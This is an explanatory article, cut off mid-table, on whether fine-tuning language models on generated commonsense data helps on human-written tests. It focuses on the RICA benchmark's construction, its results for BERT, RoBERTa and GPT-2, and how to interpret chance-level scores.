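# Does fine-tuning on large generated datasets teach language models common sense that carries over to human-written tests?

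## How commonsense knowledge is turned into training labels and tests

Commonsense knowledge is the everyday facts and expectations that nearly everyone shares, such as that lemons are sour, that a person has to be awake to eat, and that turning the knob usually opens a door. Giving computers this knowledge is one of the oldest problems in artificial intelligence. Since about 2018, researchers have often worked on it with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. One approach is to train the model on hundreds of thousands of questions or statements, each with its right answer, that a program generates from a database of everyday facts. The trained models often do much better on further questions from the same program. It is less clear whether they also do better on questions that people write.

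*RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a test of commonsense inference, gives an example of commonsense knowledge. A friend texts that she will perform in front of thousands of people tomorrow, and you tell her to take deep breaths. Your reply makes sense only if performing before a crowd tends to make people nervous and reassurance tends to calm them. Neither message mentions these tendencies, and they have exceptions, since some performers feel fine.

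Commonsense knowledge is loosely defined. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature and found that most papers rely on a phrase from 2004, "basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". That phrase also covers things people learn at school or look up, such as the capital of the United States. Do and colleagues call this referenced knowledge and distinguish it from what people learn through their own experience. They judged that about 27% (±9 points) of the items in a sample from CommonsenseQA, a widely used set of human-written questions, needed referenced knowledge.

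Common sense is hard to learn from text because writers leave it out and mention what is new or odd, a tendency known as reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, point out that "green banana" is far more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books. They also found that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave green as its top answer for the colour of most bananas. Reporting bias is the main argument for collecting everyday facts directly from people and training models on them.

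### How a language model learns and answers

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words in ordinary text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and adjusted the network until it could predict the hidden pieces from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the network on labelled examples of a specific task. This takes much less computation than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour for any of their tasks on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware.

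BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). RoBERTa has the same design and similar sizes but was trained on about nine times as much text. The early experiments on generated commonsense data, from 2018 to 2021, mostly used models of about 100 to 400 million parameters, so their scores don't directly measure what current models can do. The colour test shows how much size alone could change a result. On objects with one typical colour, RoBERTa's larger version was right 42.9% of the time, slightly worse than counting colour words next to the object's name in Google Books (43.9%). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and five worked examples in its prompt, reached 82.3%.

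In a zero-shot test, the model has had no training on examples from the test's own dataset. The model may come straight from pre-training, or it may have had extensive fine-tuning on another dataset, including a generated one. A model can therefore get a "zero-shot" score on CommonsenseQA after being fine-tuned on half a million generated commonsense questions.

Researchers usually get an answer from such a model in one of two ways. The simpler is to blank out a word and take whichever candidate the model rates as most probable. Zhou and colleagues use invented nouns for this, so that the model cannot rely on facts about real objects. For example, given that a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, the model must choose whether a prindag should float "more" or "less" than a fluberg.

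The other way is to score whole sentences. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, applied it to puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They replaced "it" first with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and took the more probable sentence as the answer. For a model that reads from left to right, the score of a sentence W with words w₁, w₂ and so on is a sum over its words:

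log P(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

BERT and RoBERTa predict a word from the words on both sides of it, so this formula does not fit them. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) instead hide each word in turn and add up the log probability of each given all the others. For multiple-choice questions, researchers join the question to each option, score the resulting sentences and often divide each score by the sentence's length, because every extra word lowers the total.

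The scoring method affects the result even when the model stays the same. Trinh and Le's word-level model got 53.8% on one set of two-option puzzles when they scored the full sentence, and 56.4% when they scored only the words after the substituted name.

### From a stored fact to a multiple-choice question

A knowledge base stores facts as triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail. For example, the triple (dog, HasA, tail) in ConceptNet records that a dog has a tail. ConceptNet grew out of a project in which volunteers typed in common knowledge. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links and 36 core relations, such as UsedFor, CapableOf and Causes. Much of ConceptNet is closer to a dictionary than to common sense. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) reports that 90% of the English triples in a later version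 record categories or word relations such as synonyms.

ATOMIC, the other main source, covers events and people. To build it, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected some 24,000 short event phrases and paid crowd workers to write what probably came before each event, what would follow, and how the people involved would feel or appear to others. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", workers wrote that X first needs to put coffee in the filter and that Y will be grateful. The dataset has 877,000 triples with nine relations. Sap and colleagues chose crowd workers over automatic extraction from text because of reporting bias, and a later comparison supports that choice. Hwang and colleagues had crowd workers rate random triples, and the workers accepted 88.5% of those from ATOMIC and 88.6% of those from ConceptNet's commonsense portion, but only 41.7% of those from TransOMCS, a much larger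 collection that a program had extracted from web sentences.

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, built a generator that turns triples such as (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier) into questions with three options. A triple may contain an error before it is turned into a question, because it may be false, or true only in some circumstances. Its terms can also be ambiguous. ConceptNet, for example, has a single entry for the English word "lead", whichever meaning the contributor meant.

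Next the program uses a template, a fixed pattern with slots, to turn the triple into the sentence "losing weight is for being healthier". Templates fit some phrases badly, and a number of the questions that Ma and colleagues made from ATOMIC were ungrammatical. The program then cuts off the tail, "being healthier", which becomes the correct answer, and leaves "losing weight is for" as the question. Removing the tail can leave a question so open that almost any answer fits.

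The wrong options, or distractors, cause the most trouble. The program draws them at random from the tails of other triples with the same relation, so they fit the same slot. It skips any triple whose head shares a content word with the question, and any tail that the knowledge base also lists as a right answer. "Feeling better", for example, cannot be a distractor here because the knowledge base also contains (losing weight, UsedFor, feeling better). If nobody had entered that triple, the program could have offered "feeling better" as a wrong answer. No knowledge base is complete, and the program cannot tell a false statement from a missing one. One generated question read "A person can", and its three options were to cost several thousand dollars, to express boredom and to check the snow level. Human raters thought all three valid.

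The program drew "embedded software" and "buying things in store" as distractors for losing weight. These are fair because they are clearly wrong, but they are so far from the topic that a model can reject them by word association alone. Choosing distractors closer to the right answer makes the question harder, but also makes it more likely that one of them is true. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of choosing distractors and concluded that nobody yet understood how to make them both fair and informative.

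### Who wrote the items

Commonsense datasets fall into three types, depending on how much of the work people did. In a generated set, a program or model produces the items, and nobody checks each one. In a human-verified set, people check the generated items and correct wrong labels. In a human-curated set, people write or vary the wording. Zhou and colleagues made all three for RICA: 257,000 generated statements, 10,000 that crowd workers checked, and 1,600 with wording that people varied by hand.

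Human checkers in RICA saw a statement beside its opposite and chose the one that agreed with common sense. Their choices corrected the labels but did not change the sentences the generator had written. A human-verified test is therefore still an in-distribution test for a model trained on the generator's output, meaning that the same process made the training and test items. An out-of-distribution test uses items from a different process, such as sentences written by people.

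The questions in CommonsenseQA are written by people, but their subject matter comes from ConceptNet. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, gave crowd workers a ConceptNet term such as "river" and three others that share a relation to it ("waterfall", "bridge", "valley"). For each of the three, the workers wrote a question that it answered and the other two did not. They never saw the relation, and their questions sometimes departed from it. For example, one question based on a location link asks what audiences clap for. If a model is trained on questions a program made from ConceptNet, the wording of CommonsenseQA is new to it but the content partly overlaps with its training data, so a good score is weaker evidence of general common sense than it may appear.

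A weakness of the in-distribution test is that artifacts carry over from training to test. An artifact is a regularity in a dataset that lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning. Human-written data has them too. In the Story Cloze Test, where the task is to pick the sensible ending to a short story, Talmor and colleagues note that models had reached high scores by looking only at the endings. A program that applies the same few rules to every item is, if anything, more likely to create artifacts.

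Scores also need to be compared with chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two options, 33% with three, and 20% with five. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the larger version of BERT scored 55.9%, far above chance but also far below the 88.9% that people scored. On RICA, which has two options, 55.9% would be only slightly better than guessing.

### Four explanations for a higher score

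A pre-trained model might get half of a generator's two-option items right, then 90% after fine-tuning on other items from that generator. The question is whether it will also do better on items that people wrote about the same kind of knowledge, and what it learned that raised its score. There are four possible answers to the second part, and more than one may contribute to a single score.

The model may have gained new knowledge. This is plausible because the triples contain facts that text tends to omit, a pattern known as reporting bias. If so, the model should improve on human-written questions that depend on those facts, but there is little reason to expect improvement on others.

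A model that produces better commonsense facts after training on triples may have become better at using knowledge it already held, rather than learning new facts. Hwang and colleagues think the training teaches a model to express directly what pre-training left implicit. In their human evaluation, a small model trained on triples beat GPT-3 by about 12 points at producing commonsense facts. But they had designed their triples to cover knowledge that language models lack, so the small model may have learned new facts. If it had become better at using old knowledge, it should also improve on facts that the training didn't cover.

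Practice with the answer format may also raise a model's score, whatever the questions are about, because pre-training never required the model to choose among options. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied pronoun puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, on which the best reported accuracy had risen sharply from chance to 89%. They found that framing the task as multiple choice raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points by itself.

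Ma and colleagues compared two ways of training RoBERTa on the same generated questions. In one, the model predicted hidden words in each question joined to its right answer. In the other, it learned to rank the right answer above the distractors. They then tested the model on CommonsenseQA.

| Source of the generated questions | No extra training | Hidden-word training | Ranking training |
|---|---|---|---|
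| ATOMIC | 45.0% | 43.8% | 64.2% |
| ConceptNet and similar sources | 45.0% | 57.3% | 67.9% |

Training on ATOMIC's facts alone did not improve the score, while training the model to rank answers added about 20 points. With ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA, the facts alone added 12 points. Format may not explain the whole advantage of ranking, because only the ranking runs showed the model wrong answers, and comparing right and wrong answers could also improve how it uses what it knows.

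Finally, the model may have learned patterns produced by the way the questions were generated. Ma and colleagues saw signs of this when they picked distractors for their similarity to the question. Accuracy on the human-written benchmarks mostly fell, and they suspected that the model had learned to choose whichever option least resembled the question. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar doubt about RICA, where the high scores on generated statements may reflect patterns left by the model that wrote them. Gains from such patterns should disappear on human-written items.

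Any of these four explanations would raise the score on held-out items from the same generator, so researchers cannot use those items to tell them apart. Human-written items can reveal a gain that rests only on patterns specific to the generator. To tell new knowledge from better use of old knowledge, researchers also need to know what the model had learned before fine-tuning, and they seldom know this for a model trained on billions of words.

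## The RICA experiment: trained on generated statements, tested on human-written ones

RICA stands for Robust Inference capability based on Commonsense Axioms. Zhou and colleagues at the University of Southern California posted a first draft in May 2020 and presented the final version at EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, in November 2021. They trained language models on generated statements and then gave them two tests. The best models got nearly nine in ten right on the human-verified test, which used the generator's sentences, and about half right on the human-curated test, which used sentences worded by people. Half right is no better than guessing.

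### From a fact about lawyers to a set of statements

Every RICA statement has a premise and a conclusion but leaves out the commonsense rule, or axiom, that connects them. One axiom is that a lawyer knows more about the law than their client does. Zhou and colleagues built RICA in five stages.

The first stage was to define three predicates, the basic pieces of a logical notation. PROP(A, p) means that A has the property p. REL(A, B, r) means that A has the relation r to B, such as being B's lawyer. COMP compares two values, and in an actual rule a word such as "more", "better" or "easier" replaces it.

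From these pieces the researchers wrote five logical templates by hand, each an if-then rule with empty slots. The lawyer axiom uses this one:

REL(A, B, r) → COMP(PROP(A, p), PROP(B, p))

In words, if A stands in relation r to B, then A has more (or less) of property p than B has.

In the third stage, a program searched for values of r and p that would make the template true. In one search, it took a list of occupations from Wikipedia, looked up each one in ConceptNet and collected whatever was listed under CapableOf. The triple (lawyer, CapableOf, know the law) supplied one row of the study's "knowledge table". The researchers designed 11 such searches. Three used ATOMIC's descriptions of how the people in an event appear to others. The program inferred from these, for example, that someone who forces something on another person is the pushier of the two. A few searches hardly needed a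 knowledge base, such as one that paired places by latitude to work out which was hotter.

Putting the lawyer row into the template gives the axiom:

REL(A, B, lawyer) → MORE(PROP(A, know the law), PROP(B, know the law))

The searches produced about 43,000 axioms, spread very unevenly across subjects. The three ATOMIC searches and one about animals (for example, a fish is more likely than a horse to be at the bottom of the sea) produced roughly 10,000 each, together more than 90% of the total. The search for materials such as glass and wood produced 126.

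In the last stage, the researchers turned each axiom into several sentences using perturbations, which reword the axiom and adjust the answer to match. For the large generated set, they used two kinds that a program can apply automatically. One negates the conclusion, and the other swaps A and B in either the premise or the conclusion. Together these turn the lawyer axiom into six statements.

| Premise | Conclusion | Missing word |
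|---|---|---|
| A is B's lawyer | A knows ___ about the law than B | more |
| A is B's lawyer | A does not know ___ about the law than B | less |
| B is A's lawyer | A knows ___ about the law than B | less |
| B is A's lawyer | A does not know ___ about the law than B | more |
| A is B's lawyer | B knows ___ about the law than A | less |
| A is B's lawyer | B does not know ___ about the law than A | more |

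The full generated set has roughly 257,000 statements, six for each of 43,000 axioms. Half of the answers in the table are "more" and half are "less", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the table's statements.

The researchers used BART, a language model that turns one text into another, to convert the logic into English. They trained it on only 200 axioms that they had put into sentences by hand. That was apparently enough, because all the sentences follow one pattern, and adding more examples made no clear difference. The researchers read 500 of BART's sentences and found grammar or fluency problems in four.

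Finally, the program replaced A and B with invented names such as "prindag" and "fluberg", which are random strings of 3 to 12 letters. People can reason about a new word almost as soon as they hear it, so the names should cause them little trouble. Invented names keep out facts about real objects. The researchers also used them to enlarge the training data by repeating statements with different names.

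### The two tests

None of these steps establishes that an axiom is true, so Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers check 10,000 of the statements, covering 1,700 axioms. Two workers judged each statement, and if they disagreed, three more voted. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.72 in the first round and 0.52 in the second, which covered only the disagreements.

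The human-verified test consists of 1,000 of these statements, chosen from those on which the workers tended to agree. They come from 170 axioms, about six statements per axiom, so the researchers seem to have kept whole axioms, with all their variants, out of the training data. If so, the test measures how well a model handles new axioms written in the same style as its training sentences.

For the human-curated test, annotators started from 80 axioms in logical form and wrote 1,600 statements. Physical, material and social axioms each make up 30% of the set, and the remaining 10% are about the order of events in time. The annotators used seven kinds of rewording, including combinations that are hard to automate. These are some of the conclusions they wrote for the premise that A is wider than B:

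| Rewording | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | A finds it harder to slip through cracks than B |
| Antonym | A finds it easier to be blocked by cracks than B |
| Paraphrase | A is worse at fitting into openings than B |
| Negated antonym | A does not find it harder to be blocked by cracks than B |
| Negated paraphrase of the antonym | A is not less impeded by small openings than B |

A complete set has 24 statements, counting the original wording, the seven rewordings and the swaps of A and B. The generated statements contain negations and swaps, but the generator did not systematically add antonyms or paraphrases. The subjects also differ, with materials making up nearly a third of the human-curated test and well under 1% of the generated axioms. So the two tests differ in more than who wrote the sentences.

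People find RICA fairly easy. Twenty volunteers who had not helped build it answered a 5% sample of the fill-in-the-word items, and the majority answer was right 91.7% of the time. One person might score somewhat lower, because a majority vote usually does better than a typical individual.

### Scores with four amounts of training

Zhou and colleagues compared a zero-shot setting with three training settings. The low-resource setting used about 1,000 human-verified statements. The high-resource setting used 8,000, each repeated with five different pairs of names, for a total of 40,000 examples. The noisy setting used 100,000 statements from 17,000 unverified axioms.

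BERT and RoBERTa had to fill in the missing comparative word, and GPT-2 had to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence than to the same sentence with the opposite word. The experiment also included BART and ERNIE, a model similar to BERT whose pre-training drew on a knowledge base of named entities. The first four columns of scores below are for the human-verified test. The last column gives each model's lowest and highest scores on the human-curated test across all training runs.

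| Model | Zero-shot | 1,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 unverified | Human-curated test, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.3% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 45.4% | 49.7–51.2% |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.1% | 49.4–50.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 53.6% | 59.1% | 82.3% | 72.4% | 49.4–50.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.8% | 59.9% | 87.0% | 78.1% | 49.7–53.9% |
| GPT-2 | 51.3% | 50.6% | 66.3% | 32.9% | 49.2–49.9% |
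| BART | 47.5% | 60.6% | 69.1% | 50.9% | 49.3–50.5% |
| ERNIE | 48.0% | – | 87.7% | 69.3% | 48.9–51.0% |

Without training, every model scored close to 50% on both tests. With 40,000 examples, RoBERTa-large and ERNIE reached almost 90% on the human-verified test, within a few points of the human score. The same training barely changed scores on the human-curated test. The highest score there in any run was 53.9%, from RoBERTa-large after training on the 100,000 unverified statements. RoBERTa-large may have learned a little that carried over, or the score may be due to chance. Guessing would rarely score that far from 50% on 1,600 independent items, but these items come from only 80 axioms and are far from independent, which makes a chance score that high more likely.

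Ten times as many axioms did not make up for unchecked labels. After training on the unverified statements, RoBERTa-large got 78.1% on the human-verified test, about nine points less than with the smaller, cleaner set. GPT-2 fell to 32.9%, well below chance, so it chose the wrong word on most items. These scores are only roughly comparable with the other columns, because the scores Zhou and colleagues report for the two tests combined imply that the human-verified test was several times larger in the noisy runs. Untrained RoBERTa-large also has a combined score of 58.8% but only 51.8% and 49.7% on the separate tests, which is impossible if all three scores come from the same items. Differences of a point or two between these scores are therefore too small to interpret.

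### More examples of the same statements

The group tracked RoBERTa-large most closely, from no training examples to 80,000.

| Training data | Human-verified test | Human-curated test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| 10% of the verified statements | 59.9% | 50.7% |
| 20% | 64.3% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 52.6% |
| All 8,000, one pair of names each | 79.1% | 52.8% |
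| All 8,000, five pairs of names each (40,000) | 87.0% | 51.7% |
| All 8,000, ten pairs of names each (80,000) | 84.7% | 51.1% |

Zhou and colleagues say this curve levels off at around 80% after about 10,000 examples, but in the main results they describe the best models as reaching almost 90%. These percentages refer to different graphs, and the difference is probably due to the number of names used. RoBERTa-large scored 79.1% when each statement appeared once and 87.0% when each appeared with five pairs of names, as in the main high-resource setting. Judging by the scores, however, this curve levels off at about 85% to 87%.

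The last three rows show that using five or ten pairs of names instead of one helped nearly every model. BERT-base rose from 54.3% with one pair to 82.6% with ten, and BERT-large from 61.0% to 85.9%. The extra pairs added no new axioms or wording, so the improvement cannot come from additional commonsense facts. The models may have learned to ignore the names and attend to the rest of the sentence, or they may simply have needed more training steps.

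ERNIE is an exception. It is listed at 87.4% on the human-verified test after training on only 5% of the data, and it stayed at about that level with all 8,000 statements, regardless of how many names were used with them. BERT needed more data to do well on that test. Neither model improved on the human-curated test, where both stayed within about a point of 50%.

### Training on other material

The models may have failed on the human-curated statements only because they had trained on sentences of a different kind. Another experiment in the study is relevant to this possibility. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 80% of a set of about 16,000 statements built from 80 axioms, and kept 10% for testing. The size of the set is consistent with the human-curated statements, each used with ten pairs of names. The experiment had two versions, one testing the models on axioms absent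 from training and the other on new statements of the axioms they had trained on.

Accuracy stayed near 50% in both. The models did slightly better on new axioms than on those in their training data, which the group took as a hint that any improvement came from "pattern-matching, not commonsense acquisition". The result also complicates the main finding, because the same kinds of model could learn from 8,000 generated statements but not from some 13,000 human-worded ones. The difference between training and test sentences therefore cannot be the whole reason for the low scores. There may have been too few axioms to learn from, or the many rewordings may have left no simple pattern to learn.

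Training on the knowledge bases directly did not help either. COMET is a language model trained to produce the tail of a triple from its head and relation. The study included two versions of GPT-2 trained this way, one on ConceptNet and one on ATOMIC, the sources of most RICA axioms. Both performed about as well as plain GPT-2, at roughly 50%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that storing commonsense knowledge is different from reasoning with it. That conclusion is reasonable, but COMET was never trained to compare two entities, so the form of the question may also have hurt its performance.

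The group also tested models trained on MNLI, a large human-written dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On RICA items recast in that form, RoBERTa and BART scored slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, mostly because they answered "neither" almost every time. This is weaker evidence of a lack of common sense, because "neither" is a defensible answer. Strictly speaking, knowing that one thing is glass and another is stone implies nothing about their transparency without the unstated rule.

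### What the errors look like

Before fine-tuning, the models strongly favoured positive-sounding words such as "more", "better" and "easier", whatever the statement was about. They therefore did well when the correct word was positive and badly when it was "less", "worse" or "harder".

| Model | Correct word is positive | Correct word is negative |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 87.2% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 45.8% | 58.7% |
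| RoBERTa-large | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-2 | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 50.9% | 48.3% |
| People | 90.0% | 93.8% |

The fine-tuned models in this table were trained on statements with equal numbers of positive and negative answers, and their training data did not include the test axioms. Zhou and colleagues suspected that word frequency caused the preference, and found that the positive words are about five times as common as the negative ones in Google's collection of digitised books. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The bias explains why the models scored 50% before fine-tuning, but it was not their only problem. Fine-tuning removed most of the bias from RoBERTa-base and GPT-2, so they no longer gave nearly the same answer every time, but their overall accuracy stayed at about 50%.

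The invented names did not significantly affect the models' scores, either before or after fine-tuning. The researchers tested this by replacing names like "prindag" with common first names in 4,800 statements about social situations, so that every word had appeared in the models' training data.

Before fine-tuning, the models' positive bias masked any differences in accuracy between types of perturbation. Once fine-tuning had reduced that bias, statements with an antonym were the hardest. Statements with a negated antonym are more complicated for a person to read, but they were not necessarily hard for the models. A model that understood the axiom should find the plain antonym at least as easy as the negated one, so the researchers suspect that the models had found some pattern specific to the negated version.

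In one check, Zhou and colleagues removed the need for commonsense knowledge by adding the missing fact to 60 unperturbed statements and their negations. For example, the models were told that prindag is glass, that fluberg is stone and that glass is more transparent than stone, and had to fill a gap to say whether prindag is "more" or "less" transparent than fluberg. RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and GPT-2 were now almost perfect, but the correct word already appeared in the sentence. When the researchers put "not" before the gap, so that the correct word became "less", the same models did worse than they had without the added fact, apparently because they had been copying "more".

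Missing knowledge can't explain that failure, because the sentence contained the necessary fact. The models could not work out what that fact implied when a single negation was involved. But this check used models without RICA training, so it doesn't establish what the fine-tuned models lacked.

The researchers also used SmoothGrad, which estimates how strongly each input word affects a prediction, to try to identify the words BERT relied on. "Than", "not" and "so" ranked highest. On average, BERT also gave weight to one or two words specific to the axiom, such as "lawyer". So it seems to have picked up the relevant words without being able to infer what followed from them. This evidence is weak, because the rankings changed when the researchers reran the method on the same sentence. They ran each statement five times with different names and counted only words that ranked in the top five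 in at least three runs.

### How Zhou and colleagues interpret the result

The RICA leaderboard, hosted by INK Lab, lists scores of 91.7% for people and 52.3% for the best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large. The only models on it are BERT, RoBERTa, BART, ERNIE and GPT-2, and no RICA score for a newer or larger model has been found. The results therefore apply to models with up to about 400 million parameters, and it is unknown how current models would do. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tests more recent models in a similar way, by putting the same piece of commonsense knowledge into seven types of question in English and Chinese, including restated, reversed and negated ones. However, it uses different items, so its scores cannot replace a new run of RICA.

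Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on similar statements brings "limited gains" and that the models "still fail to generalize to unseen inferences". They think people turn a sentence into something like a logical representation and reason from that, so the wording makes little difference, while the models follow statistical patterns in the words. They consider a model to understand an axiom only if it does as well as people on every statement made from it. The models fell far short of human performance even on average accuracy, a much more lenient measure.

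The phrase "unseen inferences" is probably too broad. The 170 axioms in the human-verified test also appear to have been new to the models, yet the best model got 87% of those statements right. The models failed on the human-curated set, which had new axioms, more varied rewordings and a different mix of subjects.

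## What a chance-level score on the human-written test does and does not show

After training on 40,000 generated examples, RoBERTa-large got 51.7% of RICA's human-curated statements right. This doesn't establish that it learned no common sense, because a model can score 50% on a two-option test without guessing, and RICA's test sentences differed from its training sentences in several ways at once. The test is also effectively smaller than 1,600 statements.

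### One axiom in 24 versions

Zhou and colleagues published all 24 statements for the axiom that a wider object has more trouble getting through cracks. Half describe getting through ("slip through cracks") and half describe being stopped ("be blocked by cracks"). Half of each kind contain "not". Eight of the 24 keep A and B in their original order, eight swap them in the premise, and eight swap them in the conclusion.

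Suppose a model has learned this axiom and processes the statements correctly except that it ignores the word "not". Given that A is wider than B, it correctly answers that A finds it "harder" to slip through cracks than B. When the conclusion reads "A does not find it ___ to slip through cracks", it answers "harder" again, though the right word is now "easier". The model gets all 12 statements without "not" right and all 12 with "not" wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

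A model could instead ignore which entity is which and always answer as if A were the wider one and the conclusion were about A. It would then get only the eight unswapped statements right, or 33%. If it also ignored "not", it would score 50%, because the two mistakes cancel in statements with both a swap and a "not".

The table gives the number of correct answers for these models and three others. "Misses opposites" means the model treats being blocked by a crack as if it were slipping through it.

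| Model | With "not" (12) | About being stopped (12) | With a swap (16) | Right word is positive (12) | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Misses opposites | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Ignores entity order | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Ignores order and "not" | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Always picks the positive word | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Guesses (on average) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

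The first four models have learned the axiom and the last two may have learned nothing, yet five of the six score 12. So an average over balanced statements can't distinguish a model that hasn't learned the axiom from one that makes a consistent mistake about language. Accuracy by type of statement can, if the types match the mistake. For example, a preference for positive words shows up only when the statements are sorted by their right answer. It doesn't show up in RICA's breakdown by rewording, because Zhou and colleagues balanced positive and negative answers within each kind of rewording.

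The models had this preference before fine-tuning, so we can infer very little about what RoBERTa-large knew from its score of about 50% at that stage. Zhou and colleagues also observed that its answers looked like guesses across all the sets of statements. Always choosing the positive word would also score about 50% on every set, since each full set is balanced.

Some of these mistakes are less likely after fine-tuning. Half of the generated statements contain "not", so a model that ignored the word would get about 50% on the human-verified test. RoBERTa-large got 87%, so it must have got at least 74% of the negated statements right. It could still have missed "not" in unfamiliar sentences, but then it should have done well on plain antonyms, which were the hardest type for the fine-tuned models.

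Missing opposites is a better candidate, because the generator did not systematically produce antonyms. But this mistake alone would make negated antonyms as hard as plain ones, and they were not. A model that overlooked both the antonym and the "not" would get negated antonyms right by accident. This would explain the result that puzzled Zhou and colleagues, but it would also make plain negations as hard as plain antonyms. No single mistake in the table explains all their results, so the models probably had several partial weaknesses, possibly including missing knowledge.

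A score well below chance is just as hard to interpret. GPT-2 got 32.9% on the human-verified test after training on unverified statements. In that test, four of the six statements made from each axiom contain a swap, so a model that ignored entity order would get two out of six, or 33.3%. The match may be a coincidence, and breaking down accuracy by entity order would show whether it is. Even if GPT-2 did ignore entity order, it could have got this score without knowing any axioms. On the lawyer statements, answering "less" when the sentence contains "not" and "more" otherwise also gets two out of six.

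### What changed between training and test

The human-verified test differs from the training data mainly in its axioms. The human-curated test differs in much more.

| | Generated training statements | Human-curated test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One sentence pattern, produced by BART | Varied phrases |
| Rewordings | Negation and swaps | Also antonyms, paraphrases and combinations |
| Axioms | Roughly 1,360, from a pool with under 1% about materials | 80, with 30% about materials |
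| Logical templates | Four | The same four and one about order in time |
| Author | A program | Annotators |

Any of these could lower the score, and RICA's results do not show how much each contributed. The time template is the easiest to assess. It covers statements such as one about a person eating dinner who was hungry beforehand. Zhou and colleagues wrote its axioms by hand for the human-curated set only, and they make up 10% of that set. If RoBERTa-large had guessed on them and kept its 87% on everything else, it would still have scored about 83%, so the new template can explain only a few of the 35 points lost.

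The test axioms may not have been entirely new to the model. In one generated axiom, a priest prays more than the person he is priest to, and in a human-curated one, he spends less time sinning than that person. Another pair links concentrating more to being more effective in one axiom and more productive in the other. If the generated versions were among the training axioms, the model had already been trained on similar rules, and the wording would explain its failure better than missing knowledge would.

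A crossed design would separate the effect of unseen axioms from the effect of human wording. Researchers would train a model on generated statements, then test it on axioms it had seen and axioms it had not, each in both generated and human wording. RICA provides results for two of these four combinations.

| | Generated wording | Human wording |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom seen in training | Not tested | Not tested |
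| New axiom | 87.0% | 51.7% |

The most useful missing result is a model's score on human-worded items whose axioms it saw in training. For the lawyer axiom, the model would train on generated statements that a lawyer knows more about the law than the client, then be tested on the human-curated version, in which the lawyer is "less ignorant of the law". If it failed on items like this, the change of wording would be enough to explain the chance-level score, and that score would be little evidence of which rules the model had learned. If it succeeded on them but still failed on new axioms in human wording, it would have learned the trained rules well enough to recognise them in other words, but not be able to supply rules it was never taught.

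A clean comparison would need the same templates and the same mix of subjects in all four groups. The human wording should also be introduced in stages, starting with only negation and swaps and adding antonyms and paraphrases later. Otherwise the results for human wording would mix the effects of new vocabulary and new kinds of rewording. Having people write some statements in the generator's fixed pattern would test the effect of authorship on its own.

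For the row on new axioms, researchers also need to keep all the statements of an axiom together, in either training or test. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the same advice for texts by the same person. A classifier can learn a speaker's habits, so if that speaker appears in both training and test, its score will overstate how well it classifies texts by new people.

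### How much evidence 1,600 statements provide

The training set is also less varied than its size suggests. Ignoring differences in names, its 40,000 examples contain only 8,000 statements of roughly 1,360 rules. A model trained on them gets a lot of practice with one sentence pattern but much less exposure to different pieces of common sense.

The test has a similar problem because it averages 20 statements for each of its 80 axioms. If a model has not learned that glass is more transparent than stone, it may get many of that axiom's statements wrong, so 20 statements about glass and stone provide less evidence than 20 about different things.

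Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of items in each group, or the average if the groups differ in size. The correlation r measures how alike the results are within a group. It is 0 if knowing one result gives no information about the others, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score.

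The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score of p on n independent items. It is about 1.2 points for a score near 50% on 1,600 independent items. Clustering among the items multiplies it by the square root of the design effect. The table applies these calculations to RoBERTa-large's 53.9%, the highest human-curated score in RICA.

| r | Design effect | Effective number of items | Standard error | 95% interval for the score |
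|---|---|---|---|---|
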